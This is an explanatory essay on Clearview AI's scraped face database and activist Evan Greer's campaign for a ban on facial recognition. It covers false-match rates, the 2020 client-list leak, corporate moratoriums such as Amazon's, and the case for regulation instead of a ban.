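# Evan Greer on Clearview AI and scraped face databases

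## Clearview AI, Evan Greer and the disclosures of January 2020

Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition software, which compares a face in one image with faces in others to find or confirm an identity. A police officer can upload a photograph of an unknown person and get back photographs from the web that appear to show the same person, with links to the source pages. Clearview built its database by scraping, which means copying material from websites automatically, usually without asking the site or the people shown. Evan Greer of the US digital-rights group Fight for the Future has opposed the company since 2020 and wants an outright legal ban instead of conditions on use.

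Clearview had avoided almost all public attention until 18 January 2020, when the New York Times published Kashmir Hill's *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (2020). Hill reported that the company had a database of more than three billion images, which it claimed to have taken from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other sites. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its app in the past year, but declined to list them. It had also licensed the app to at least a handful of private firms for security purposes. Officers told the Times that they had used the app in cases from shoplifting to murder, though they knew little about how it worked or who ran it. The Times also found code for pairing the app with augmented-reality glasses, which could let a wearer identify people on sight. Two days after Hill's report, the security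 writer Bruce Schneier quoted it at length in *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition* (2020).

The count of 600 agencies may include some that only tried the app, because Clearview handed out free trials "with no strings attached". BuzzFeed News, which had been collecting Clearview's emails to police through public records requests, found 12 police deals in a database of government contracts. Yearly subscriptions were cheap. Atlanta's police paid $6,000 for three one-year licences, when rival bidders wanted $42,000 or more.

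### How a search works

Two official inquiries later took evidence from Clearview about its software. Canadian regulators published theirs as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). In Britain a lower tribunal heard the company's general counsel, and the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reproduces its findings of fact. Some of the British detail describes the service as it stood in 2022, but the sequence is the same in both accounts:

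1. Automated programs visit public web pages and copy the images, along with the page address, any caption and, on social media, the name of the profile.
2. Face-detection software, similar to that in many mobile phones, picks out the images that contain a face.
3. A neural network turns each face into a faceprint, a list of numbers that a computer can compare with the lists for other faces. Clearview's had 512 numbers. Photographs of the same person should give similar lists, and the system stores similar lists close together to speed up searching.
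4. An officer uploads a photograph. The system computes a faceprint for it and compares that with the faceprints in the database.
5. The officer sees up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity, each with a link to its source page. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber one a weaker likeness. The system gives no percentage of confidence and leaves it to the officer to decide whether two pictures show the same person.

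Website owners can use a small file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but nothing forces the visitors to comply. Clearview told the Canadian regulators that its crawler obeyed these files. The British tribunal found that this was true of the general crawler Clearview ran itself, but that the scrapers it used from outside contractors, each aimed at a single website, ignored them. Neither kind got past password protection.

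Police already searched photographs by face before Clearview, typically in files of arrest photographs. People in those files know that the picture exists and who holds it, because officers arrested them and took it. Clearview's database can include people who were never arrested, told or asked. The Canadian regulators concluded that it covered a vast number of people in Canada, including children, and that the great majority had never been implicated in a crime and never would be. They added that in many cases someone other than the person shown must have put the picture online.

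The regulators found that Clearview kept images and faceprints after the source had gone from the internet, so someone who took down a party photograph could still turn up in a police search years later. In January 2020, as Weiss (2020) reported, people had no way to get their images deleted. Clearview was working on a tool for this, but only for pictures that had already disappeared from the rest of the web.

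The contrast with older police practice is only partial, because federal agents had also searched the faces of people who had not been arrested. In July 2019 the Washington Post revealed that agents of the FBI and of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had run face searches on millions of driver's licence photographs. But state agencies hold those photographs, and legislatures can tell the agencies what to do with them, whereas Clearview is a private company that holds its own copies.

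Clearview told the Canadians that it ran an image search engine over public material, and that searching for someone's face did no more harm than searching for their name on Google. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because you must already know who someone is to search for their name, while a face search can start with a photo of a stranger. Police want face search for that reason, and a stalker would too.

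### What a search of three billion images returns

The size of the database also affects how often the software points to the wrong person, an error known as a false match. Take an invented rate, for illustration only and not a measurement of Clearview: the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. Then one search gives, on average,

3,000,000,000 images × 1/1,000,000 = 3,000 false matches

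above the similarity threshold, the score at which the software counts two faces as a match. The same software, searching a file of 1.6 million mugshots, would give one or two. To bring the average below one per search of Clearview's database, the rate would have to be better than one in three billion.

NIST (2022), the US government's standards institute, explains that when errors are rare, the chance that a search produces a false match is roughly the false-match rate multiplied by the number of people enrolled. With billions of images at the rate in the example, errors are no longer rare and at least one false match is practically certain. Real systems can depart from this formula, and NIST identifies one algorithm that does. Clearview's database also holds many pictures of the same people, so its false matches would come in clumps. The example therefore shows only the direction and rough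 scale of the problem.

An officer doesn't see 3,000 wrong faces, because Clearview lists at most 120 results, with the closest likenesses first. If nothing in the database is similar enough, the search returns nothing. In lecture slides, Grother, a scientist at NIST, distinguishes between giving a reviewer a ranked list of fixed length and showing only candidates above a set score. Clearview does some of both. When the person sought has clear photographs online, those will probably fill the top of the list, and the lookalikes further down will do little harm.

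If the person is not in the database, every result is false, as *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) notes, and the officer cannot tell from the list that the person is missing. A green circle means only that two lists of numbers are close. A wrong face at the top of the list also becomes more convincing as the database grows. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes research in which adding people raised the similarity scores of wrong candidates and left those of right ones largely unchanged.

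Clearview's defence is that a human makes the decision. It told the Canadian regulators that it supplies potential matches, much as a witness does at a line-up, and that police must decide what to do with them. Atlanta's police said they had warned investigators that a match alone was not grounds for an arrest. The source links help, since an officer can use them to check details such as whether the person lives in the right city. But people are poor at comparing faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave participants lists of candidates that software had picked from a large database of passport photographs. The participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Human review removes some false matches, but it is much less reliable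 than Clearview's line-up comparison implies.

### Clearview's claims and the New York case

Clare Garvie, who studied police use of facial recognition at Georgetown University, told Hill that there was "no data to suggest" that Clearview's software was accurate. Clearview had told Atlanta's police that it found the right match 98.6 per cent of the time among a million faces, and listed lower scores for Google and Tencent. BuzzFeed News found both rivals in the published results of MegaFace, a University of Washington benchmark, but not Clearview. The British tribunal later accepted that Clearview had scored above 99 per cent in a NIST test, so the algorithm itself is probably good. But it may be less accurate on a much larger database. The test galleries that NIST describes for one-to-many searches hold 1.6 million and 12 million people, and the database Clearview was selling was 3,000 times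 the size of a million-face test set.

Clearview also overstated what its software had done. In August 2019 a man left rice cookers that looked like bombs in a New York subway station. That November, police in all 50 states received an email with the subject line "How a Terrorism Suspect Was Instantly Identified With Clearview". The New York Police Department told BuzzFeed News that Clearview had played no part and that its officers had compared a still from a surveillance video with arrest photographs. Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, replied that "multiple agencies" had used the app on the case. After the state police and the transit authority denied involvement, Ton-That said a federal agency had used it, but did not name the agency. Clearview advertised two other New York cases in which it had sent a lead to a public tip line. The police said they had not used Clearview to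 identify either suspect.

The department's spokesperson had told BuzzFeed News that there was "no institutional relationship" with Clearview, but that account soon came into question too. Within days the New York Post reported that some officers did have the app, and S.T.O.P.'s *Clearview and the NYPD* (2020), a statement from a New York privacy group, accused the department of misleading the public. S.T.O.P. was lobbying for a surveillance-oversight bill at the time and had a reason to make the accusation. But Ton-That also contradicted the department, saying it had been using the product on a demo basis for months.

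### Greer's campaign before Clearview

Greer is a Boston-based activist, writer and musician who was deputy director of Fight for the Future in 2020 and is now its director, shaping its campaigns' strategy and messaging. The group, founded in 2011, became known for mass online protests, first against SOPA and PIPA, two US bills it opposed as web censorship, and then in support of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

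Fight for the Future used the same methods against facial recognition six months before the Times reported on Clearview. On 9 July 2019, days after the disclosure about driver's licences, it launched BanFacialRecognition.com, where visitors could write to their lawmakers (Fight for the Future, 2019). The group described itself as the first national organisation to demand a complete federal ban on government use of the technology. "We don't need to regulate it, we need to ban it entirely," Greer said, in a statement that also compared facial recognition to nuclear weapons.

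By then, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were asking for regulation themselves. Hellmann (2019) reported in *Advocacy group launches national campaign to ban facial-recognition technology from government use* that Greer called this an "industry trap" because it skipped the question of whether government agencies should use the software at all. In a BuzzFeed News op-ed the same month, "Don't Regulate Facial Recognition. Ban It", Greer explained the suspicion that companies ask Congress for laws and then help to write them, so that the laws set conditions under which sales continue.

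The op-ed makes two objections. The first is that the software misidentifies women and people of colour more often, which leads to false arrests. The campaign was careless with its evidence on this. Its website said that the technology picks the wrong person up to 98 per cent of the time. Biometric Update's *U.S. advocacy group launches campaign for national ban* traced that figure to London, where police had confirmed only 2 of 104 alerts. The figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, which can be very high even when the software errs on very few of the faces it scans. Greer's second objection is that even if the algorithms "worked perfectly", face scanning would allow the tracking of a whole population on a scale no earlier surveillance could reach. More accurate software would weaken the first objection but strengthen the second. The second also fits Clearview better, because an error-free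 version of its software could identify almost anyone with a photograph online.

David Scalzo, whose firm was an early investor in Clearview, gave Hill the opposite view: "Laws have to determine what's legal, but you can't ban technology." Greer had invited that reply by writing that facial recognition was too dangerous to exist, but the law she asked for was more modest. It would stop government agencies from using the software, keep it out of public places and bar it from contracts between the state and private firms. Such a law would not require eliminating the technology, and Clearview would have lost its police customers, including those on free trials. It would not clearly have stopped the scraping, or sales to private companies for use on their own premises. That gap mattered more after a client list leaked in February 2020 and Fight for the Future (2020) pointed out that Macy's and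 Best Buy were on it.

On 18 July 2019 Fight for the Future added a map of known uses and a toolkit for local campaigners. In *NEW* (2019), the group conceded that secrecy made a complete list nearly impossible. The announcement named Amazon's Ring doorbells but not Clearview, which had begun giving trials to British clients the month before. By early September more than 30 organisations had endorsed a federal ban on police use, according to the group's *30+ organizations plan grassroots push to ban law enforcement use* (2019). Atlanta's police signed their agreement with Clearview that month.

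## The call for a ban widens from police to companies, January to April 2020

In a letter on 27 January 2020, nine days after Hill's article, more than 40 organisations asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that advises the US government, to recommend that federal agencies suspend their use of facial recognition. EPIC (2020), a privacy group, announced the letter, and EFF (2020), a digital-rights group, listed Fight for the Future among the signatories. The letter mentioned Clearview and the bias of existing systems, but the signatories said they did not believe better accuracy "would justify further deployment".

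The letter sought only a moratorium, and only for federal agencies, although most of Clearview's paying customers were state and local police. Fight for the Future's own petition that month, in an email signed by Greer's colleague Caitlin, demanded a ban on all government and police use. But a ban on government use would not prevent one danger the email described, which was that anyone might soon be able to photograph you in the street and find out who you were (Fight for the Future, 2020).

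On 5 February, the day before the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on facial recognition, Greer next commented in Fight for the Future's *Congress needs to stop messing around and ban facial recognition* (2020). "There's no safe way to use this technology," she said. She argued that less biased algorithms would not help because face scanning would still automate existing discrimination. In the same release, the group also supported a ban on "most private and institutional use". This was already a harder line than in November 2019, when Greer had asked lawmakers to ban government use but only to "severely limit" private and commercial use.

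### The client list and the wider ban

On 26 February Clearview admitted that an intruder had obtained its list of customers. The next day BuzzFeed News published an analysis of internal logs from an unnamed source. People at 2,228 police agencies, companies and other institutions had opened accounts and run nearly 500,000 searches, mostly on free trials. More than 200 companies had accounts, although Ton-That had said on television that month that the product was "strictly for law enforcement". Macy's, a paying customer, had run more than 6,000 searches, and Kohl's had run more than 2,000. Tor Ekeland, a lawyer for Clearview, said the information contained "numerous inaccuracies" but did not identify any.

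Many of these organisations did not know their staff had the app. Home Depot asked BuzzFeed News why it thought the company was a client, although the logs showed five Home Depot accounts and nearly 100 searches. The New York police had denied any formal relationship with Clearview but had run more than 11,000 searches, the most of any organisation on the list.

Greer told BuzzFeed News that people who talked only about government and police use were "missing the bigger picture". In Fight for the Future's *Clearview’s leaked client list shows why lawmakers must ban facial recognition surveillance* (2020), issued the same day, she called on Congress to ban use "not just by government agencies but by corporations too". The release then set out the new demand. Besides the ban on government use, lawmakers should forbid private individuals, institutions and corporations to use facial recognition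 in any of these cases:

- in public places
- for surveillance
- without the knowledge and affirmative consent of the people whose faces it scans, meaning that they have actively agreed and not merely failed to object.

The release gave unlocking a phone as an example of a use with consent, which would stay legal because the owner has chosen it and nobody is watching anyone. A shop that checks customers' faces against a list of suspected shoplifters would break the law on at least two counts. Paying by face at a till is harder to classify. The customer agrees to it, but a shop is arguably a public place, and according to the release, such "seemingly innocuous" uses get people used to handing over biometric data. The release did not say explicitly whether the ban would cover them.

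The new demand would have left Clearview with almost no lawful customers, because the people in its database had not agreed to be there. It might also have applied to the database itself. If computing a faceprint counts as using the technology, Clearview would have needed consent before anyone ran a search. This was not explicit in the release, and a law would have to specify it.

The group had in effect held this position since 5 February at the latest, and on 27 February it made the position an official demand with stated limits. Congress did not immediately take up the part of the demand that covered companies. *Clearview AI revelations spark action on use of facial recognition* (Choi, Lepow and colleagues, 2020) describes two bills from June 2020, both of which dealt with government use.

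### Would closing Clearview be enough?

Greer called Clearview "just the tip of the iceberg" in both February statements. If it shut down, she said, there would be "a dozen even shadier companies ready to take their place". She did not name any. Plenty of other companies do make good facial recognition software. Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing* reported that when Clearview first entered the federal test of one-to-many searches in 2021, the Chinese company SenseTime came top overall, and Idemia and NEC also did well. More recently, Biometric Update reported that ICE agents use an app based on NEC's technology to identify suspected immigration violators and, increasingly, protesters.

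But Clearview's special asset was its scraped database, which a rival algorithm doesn't replace. Chicago's police told BuzzFeed News that they first searched their own mugshots with another company's software, DataWorks, and tried Clearview if there was no match. Closing Clearview would have taken away that second search, at least until somebody rebuilt the database. Rebuilding it looks feasible, since Clearview had only about ten employees in early 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*, and the photographs were still on the web.

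So Greer was probably right that action against one company would not be enough. But this does not show that a ban is needed, because a law requiring consent for every faceprint, or a warrant for every police search, would also bind the company's successors.

### What the leak revealed about security

In its 27 February release, the group also asked how anyone could trust Clearview with biometric data when the company could not keep its own client list secure. The passage is unsigned, so the wording may not be Greer's.

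Clearview answered that the two kinds of data were separate. In a March letter to the House science committee, Ekeland (2020) wrote that the intruder had obtained only the names of client organisations and the number of accounts and searches for each. If so, the leak was not direct evidence that the faces were at risk. But the committee had also asked whether outsiders checked the company's security, and Ekeland replied that such assessments were "on our roadmap". Nobody independent could confirm his account of the leak. Weiss reported that an outside firm also got into one of Clearview's cloud repositories that spring.

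If someone stole Clearview's database, the photographs would reveal little, because they were already public. The faceprints and the links to source pages would be far more valuable, because a thief could use them to build the same search and run it without an account. The people in the database could not change their faces the way they could change a stolen password. This is a good reason to object to one company holding billions of faceprints, but a weaker reason to object to facial recognition in general, since a police force searching its own arrest photographs holds much less that is worth stealing.

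### Contact tracing

In April Ton-That told NBC News that Clearview was talking to federal and state authorities about tracing the contacts of people with COVID-19. BuzzFeed News' *A US Senator Wants To Know Which Federal Authorities Are Using Clearview* explained that the idea was to use facial recognition to follow where an infected person had been and whom they might have met. Fight for the Future (2020) issued a statement on 29 April in which Greer's full comment was "Absolutely the fuck not." Sarah Roth-Gaudette, the group's executive director, said in it that there might be ways for technology to improve contact tracing but that this was "clearly not one of them". Greer told BuzzFeed News that Clearview was exploiting the crisis to sell "dangerous, invasive, and utterly ineffective surveillance software".

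The description "ineffective" was not based on a trial, but the doubts were reasonable because it was unclear how Clearview would get pictures of infected people or follow their movements at scale. Phones offered another way to do this. Three states were already using location data, and Apple and Google were working on a Bluetooth system.

Senator Ed Markey asked Clearview which agencies were involved. Ekeland (2020) answered in May that the company had held confidential talks with "a small number of public officials" but did not name them. He added that Clearview offered only searches after the fact, not real-time surveillance. This does not resolve the objection, because officials could still upload security camera stills a day later and learn who had stood next to whom.

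### Harm when it works and harm when it errs

Greer's claim that the software would be both invasive and ineffective repeated an argument she had been making since 2019, that facial recognition is dangerous whether or not it works. Fight for the Future had staged a demonstration of this in Washington on 14 November 2019. Three activists in white jumpsuits walked around Capitol Hill, busy metro stations and the lobbyists' offices on K Street with phones strapped to their heads. The phones used Rekognition, Amazon's commercial facial recognition software, to compare passers-by with a database of members of Congress, journalists and Amazon lobbyists. Fight for the Future promised in *NOW* (2019) to delete the data after two weeks.

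Fight for the Future's website gave the tally as one member of Congress, 7 journalists, 25 lobbyists and 13,707 unidentified faces. The match for the member of Congress, Mark DeSaulnier of California, was correct. A month later, Fight for the Future (2019) described the other 32 matches as false and said the software had also identified the singer Roy Orbison, who died in 1988.

If all 32 were false, the error rate depends on what you divide by:

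32 false matches / 13,740 scans ≈ 0.23 per cent of scans

32 false matches / 33 matches ≈ 97 per cent of matches

Both figures are correct. As with the London alerts, most matches were wrong even though errors were rare, here because hardly anyone walking past was in the database. The second figure would matter to an officer who stops people because of an alert.

There are reasons not to rely on either. On the day, Vice's *Activists in Jumpsuits Are Scanning the Faces of DC Residents* reported that the same 33 people had been identified, and Greer said "we'll see after the fact how accurate it is". In its later statement of 5 February, the group called the matches false but didn't explain how anyone had checked. The tally also omits the similarity threshold, which can change the result completely, and nobody counted the lawmakers who walked past unrecognised. The demonstration therefore can't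 give an error rate for police work, let alone for Clearview, which is a different product. It did show that a few people with phones could legally scan thousands of strangers without asking them.

That last point upset some people on the same side. Chris Gilliard, an expert on digital discrimination, objected that the activists were scanning thousands of people without consent, many of them Black or perhaps undocumented, "to prove a point". Greer replied that the team had chosen places where people were already under surveillance. The objection is fair, but it also supports her view that even a correct scan can itself be harmful.

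Documented misidentifications are better evidence of harm from errors than the demonstration. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) cites an Innocence Project count of at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people who were wrongfully accused. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* includes in its references a 2026 count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests. These cases involve facial recognition generally, not only Clearview.

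### Clearview's accuracy tests

Clearview replied that its software made hardly any errors. It first relied on a panel it called independent, made up of a former chief judge of New York, an AI researcher and a policy writer. In October 2019 the panel searched Clearview's database for 834 federal and state legislators, checked the top two results for each and found no mistakes. Clearview said the test followed the method the ACLU used in 2018, when Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photographs.

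The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, rejected the comparison in *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn’t Make Your Face Surveillance Product*. The ACLU had searched for members of Congress among photographs of other people, so any match was an error. Clearview had searched for politicians whose pictures were in its database, so the panel never found out what happens when a person is missing from it.

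From 2021 Clearview could cite NIST's tests instead. Its first result was above 99 per cent for every demographic group in one-to-one verification, where the software checks whether two photographs show the same person. Police use Clearview for one-to-many searches, and it entered that test a month later. NIST tested an algorithm that Clearview submitted in June 2024 on searches for people in a gallery of 1.6 million. It reports that the software failed to rank the right person first in 0.08 per cent of searches with frontal mugshots and 4.42 per cent with profile views. These are very good scores, but they apply only to people who are in the gallery, so they leave open the question the ACLU had asked about the panel.

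Consumer Watchdog quotes Markey's 2023 answer that NIST's testing "is not designed to replicate real-world conditions". NIST tests the algorithm a company submits, not the company's cloud service with its own database and users. Poor photographs also affect accuracy, though perhaps differently than critics assume. Cuellar and colleagues made computer-generated faces blurred, dark, low in resolution or turned to one side, then used an open-source algorithm to search for each among 167 others. As the pictures got worse, the software mostly failed to find people who were there. False matches were most common near the original quality. Both kinds of error were more common for women and Black people.

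This is some comfort, since a missed match is less likely than a false one to put an innocent person in jail, but 167 faces is a very small gallery. Cuellar and colleagues also note that facial recognition has a false positive rate of 0.0001 per cent on good images, compared with 0.1 per cent for fingerprint comparison. If that one-in-a-million rate applies to each comparison, a search of three billion images would still produce 3,000 false matches, as in the earlier example.

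### Regulation instead of a ban

Cuellar and colleagues conclude that facial recognition is a valuable investigative tool when properly validated and regulated. Many people who dislike mass surveillance agree. *Regulate facial recognition, don't ban it* (2022), an article from the libertarian Cato Institute reprinted in the Washington Examiner, argues that police could use the software to find missing children, lost adults with dementia and suspects in violent crimes. It proposes banning real-time scanning, restricting which databases police may search, requiring public hearings and setting a minimum threshold for matches. Colorado and Washington already require a warrant or court order for some uses, according to *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026).

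The Cato article's main example is Virginia, which passed one of the strictest bans in the country in 2021. A year later the same lawmakers decided to lift it, and other places were planning similar reversals because they feared a rise in violent crime. This is a problem for Greer, who called a ban by Congress "the only solution". A ban lasts only as long as a majority supports it, and one without exceptions is easy to attack after a frightening crime. But the article gives no evidence that Virginia's ban had let any criminals escape, so the reversal is better evidence about politics than about whether the ban was a good idea.

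The strongest evidence for Greer here is how little control police chiefs had over the app. Raleigh's police department stopped working with Clearview because it could not get the company to comply fully with an audit, and in February 2020 it prohibited officers from using the app. Officers kept using it by signing up for free trials. If officers evade a total prohibition, they would surely evade a rule that allowed only some searches. But Raleigh is also an awkward example for a ban, because the officers ignored a prohibition. To work better than Raleigh's prohibition, a ban would have to bind the seller as well as the officers, and regulation could do that too. For instance, a rule that police may search only arrest photographs would end their use of Clearview without ending their use of facial recognition.

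Whether to allow any police use depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, and Greer thought it could be very bad. On 5 February she said that AI-powered monitoring was "as dangerous as nuclear or biological weapons", and she repeated the comparison on 27 February. Luke Stark, a digital media scholar, had made a related comparison in 2019, calling facial recognition "the plutonium of AI". Samuel (2019), in *Scanned lawmakers*, reports Stark's argument that the danger is built into the technology, because turning faces into numbers lets governments sort people by race. China was already using facial recognition to track Uighurs.

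Greer's comparison is wrong if taken literally. A nuclear weapon can kill hundreds of thousands of people in a day, while facial recognition needs a police force or a stalker to act on the result. Fight for the Future's own proposal would let people keep the technology on their phones, and nobody would suggest a similar exception for nuclear weapons. The comparison is also a poor guide to enforcing a ban. Governments can control nuclear weapons partly because the material is rare and hard to make, but Fight for the Future had just shown that anyone could rent facial recognition from Amazon.

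A more modest version is easier to defend. Samuel suggests treating facial recognition as illegal by default and allowing rare exceptions, because it will be hard to go back once cameras can identify everyone in the street. This is close to what Fight for the Future proposed for private use on 27 February, but it could also let police use the technology to find a missing child, an exception Greer was not willing to make.

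## Why Greer rejects company pledges and industry-drafted rules, 2020 to 2024

Greer's case for a ban depends on the claim that nothing weaker will work. Between 2020 and 2024 she argued that a company can withdraw a promise to restrict facial recognition whenever it likes, and that while the promise lasts, other companies keep selling the technology and other agencies keep buying it. She also argued that companies use such promises to calm public anger and then help write lenient laws. She made these points a few at a time in separate press statements, so the single argument presented here is a reconstruction. She said least about how a promise might reduce the pressure for a law.

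### Promises a company can take back

Clearview made a promise of this kind in May 2020, while a court was considering a temporary injunction to stop it using the data of current and past Illinois residents. David Mutnick had requested the injunction after suing in January under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires companies to get consent before collecting faceprints. According to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition*, Clearview told the judge that an injunction was unnecessary because it was cancelling the account of every customer outside government and every account in Illinois, including police accounts. EPIC's *Under Scrutiny, Clearview Plans to Cancel Accounts With Private Companies* (2020) also linked the promise to the threat of an injunction.

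A judge can punish a company that breaks an injunction, whereas Clearview could have dropped its own policy once the case was over. Some of the promise also required little change, because Macy's had ended its contract in January and Clearview had already cancelled the account of the Zellman Group, a loss-prevention consultancy, and refunded it.

Other parts of Clearview's promise could hardly have worked. To keep Illinois faces out of its database, the company said it would skip photos whose metadata, the hidden record of when and where they were taken, pointed to the state. But social media sites, its main source, typically strip metadata from posted photos. Clearview also said it would skip web addresses containing words such as "Chicago", but that would not catch a Chicagoan's Instagram page. Greer's argument fits this promise well, although applying it here is an inference. According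 to the ACLU, the bar on most private customers became binding only through a 2022 settlement.

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police for one year. IBM had just announced that it was leaving the business, and the next day Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to police until there were "national standards". In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). In Fight for the Future's *Civil rights groups score Amazon win*, Greer asked what "until further notice" meant. She said Amazon could "flip the switch" and resume sales to police at any time, and that such a dangerous technology should not depend on "the whims of corporations".

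Amazon doesn't appear to have lifted its moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations. The service terms that its cloud division, AWS, updated in May 2026 still include it, with an exception for finding missing persons. The moratorium has lasted six years, while Virginia's lawmakers decided to lift their statutory ban after one, so a voluntary rule can outlast a law if the company has reasons to keep it.

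Whether Amazon kept its moratorium is disputed. In 2024 Charles Forrest, a former employee who was suing the company in Britain, alleged that it had sold Rekognition to British police. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reported that Amazon at first replied mainly that no law required it to keep its self-imposed pause. Amazon then denied breaking the moratorium. Nobody had verified Forrest's documents, so his allegation proves little about what Amazon did. Amazon's first reply is more informative because it concedes Greer's point that the pledge wasn't legally binding.

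### Other agencies and other sellers

In June 2020 Greer had been more concerned about who the pauses did not cover. In her statement in Fight for the Future's *Amazon and Microsoft facial recognition “moratorium” is a public relations stunt* (2020), she pointed out that Amazon had marketed its software to ICE and had not said whether the pause covered other government agencies. Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, also kept more than 1,000 partnerships with police departments. By May 2021 Greer put the number at over 2,000.

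The 2026 terms only partly answer her question. The moratorium applies to "police departments". Separate conditions allow any "Law Enforcement Agency" to use face comparison in criminal investigations if it meets requirements such as having a trained person make the decisions and telling the public how it uses the software. These conditions would rarely apply if the moratorium covered every such agency, so some agencies can presumably still use face comparison. Computer Weekly asked the FBI what access it had to Rekognition, and the FBI declined to comment.

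The pause doesn't cover armies. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* summarises leaked documents which indicate that a military department sent the photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 for analysis. Amazon said it could not see its customers' workloads. If so, it can refuse a customer it knows is a police department, but it can't easily tell what its other customers do with the software.

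The pauses also did not affect companies that never offered one. Greer had said in February 2020 that shadier firms would replace Clearview if it closed, and the same reasoning applies to Amazon, although she didn't say so. A company with a famous brand and many other products can do without police customers, but Clearview was dropping its private customers and could not. It kept selling to police. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU welcomed Amazon's extension but called on governments to end police use of the technology "regardless which company is selling it".

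Police departments make voluntary rules too. In November 2020, BuzzFeed News revealed that more than 25 Los Angeles police employees had run nearly 500 Clearview searches. The department then barred outside facial recognition software but still let officers use the county's system. Fight for the Future responded through its campaign director, Caitlin Seeley George, rather than Greer. In the group's *This is why we need legislation that bans facial recognition*, she asked how many other departments had officers using the technology "without even telling their superiors" and called for a federal law.

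The Los Angeles rule came only after journalists exposed the searches, and officers in Raleigh had already ignored a similar rule. A statute might not have revealed the searches any sooner, but it could have made Clearview liable for giving officers accounts, which a police chief's order cannot do.

### Consent as a condition of work or care

In April 2021 more than 20 organisations, including Fight for the Future, published an open letter calling for a ban on corporate and other private use of facial recognition. Common Dreams printed it with comments from Greer, who argued that asking people to opt in would not solve the problem. If employees must accept constant face scanning to have a job, she said, "that's not meaningful consent". She said the same of patients who have to hand over biometric data to get hospital treatment.

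According to the letter, Amazon's delivery drivers had to agree to AI surveillance, including facial identification, or lose their jobs. The letter also cites Apple as an example of what a company can leave out when it writes its own rules. Apple had banned facial recognition on its employees when they visited manufacturing sites, but had not given factory workers the same protection.

The group's February 2020 demand made an exception for face scanning done with a person's "knowledge and affirmative consent". On a loose reading, an employer could meet that condition by adding a clause to a contract. Greer's comments imply a stricter reading, in which consent counts only if people can refuse without losing something they need. Unlocking a phone by face scan would still qualify, because the owner can type a passcode instead.

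But Greer also said that most people "have no idea what the dangers of this technology are", and that it was wrong to put the burden on them. If people can't consent to something they don't understand, then most phone owners haven't consented either, and the exception no longer holds. The letter's signatories called for a ban on "the vast majority" of uses, so they evidently expected some to remain legal, but they did not explain how to choose them.

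A regulator could relieve the pressure on workers without a ban by requiring employers to offer a badge or PIN to anyone who declines a face scan. Greer probably would not have settled for this, since she thought even scanning your face to buy a burrito came with "significant risks".

### Who writes the rules

In June 2020 Greer returned to her 2019 warning about an "industry trap". She said Amazon and Microsoft were calling for regulation because they wanted "their corporate lawyers to help write the legislation". She predicted that Amazon would spend the year making its software more accurate, then lobby for "industry-friendly" rules that reassured the public and protected its profits. In 2021 she said Amazon was trying to "dodge pressure" with a "PR half-measure".

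This is the closest Greer came to saying that pledges ease the pressure for a law, and she didn't say the tactic was working. She called the first pauses a sign that organising had made facial recognition "politically toxic", and the campaigners described the 2021 extension as a victory and a reason to press harder.

Greer also thought in 2020 that Congress would probably limit police use soon. Six years later, members of Congress were still trying to pass a moratorium on federal use (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*), so her fear of a lenient federal law is largely untested. The company pauses may have contributed to the delay, but Congress is also slow on many subjects where no company has promised anything.

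By 2023 Greer was applying the same argument to AI regulation in general. On 1 November Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held one of a series of AI forums and invited Clearview's chief executive, Ton-That. Greer said this was "like inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety" (Fight for the Future, 2023). She said Clearview's business model was "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights and that Congress should pass laws to end companies like it. Fight for the Future also complained that Schumer had initially excluded civil rights organisations while inviting the heads of big technology companies.

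In *AI Insight Forum*, his written statement for the event, Ton-That (2023) accepted that many people had been concerned, "and rightly so", about police misuse, bias and the loss of privacy. He said Clearview had put its algorithm through NIST's tests, required officers to enter a case number and a reason before each search, and given police leaders tools to monitor use. He credited the software with helping a Homeland Security task force identify 311 missing and exploited children in three weeks. He also wrote that a public defender in Florida had used it to find a witness whose testimony cleared a man facing 15 years in jail.

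These benefits are serious, even though the account of them comes from Clearview, and Greer's statement did not address them. A complete ban might have left the Florida defendant without his witness. The safeguards are less impressive because they cover accuracy and misuse by police, but none involves asking the people in the database for permission, and Clearview could drop any of them at any time.

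Ton-That also said that he welcomed regulation and wanted it to ensure that police could keep searching public information after the fact, which is what Clearview sells. Greer had said that companies would ask for rules like this. But the arsonist comparison ignores that senators can listen to a company without letting it draft the bill. It also assumes that Clearview's business is comparable to a crime, which many of the senators had presumably not yet decided.

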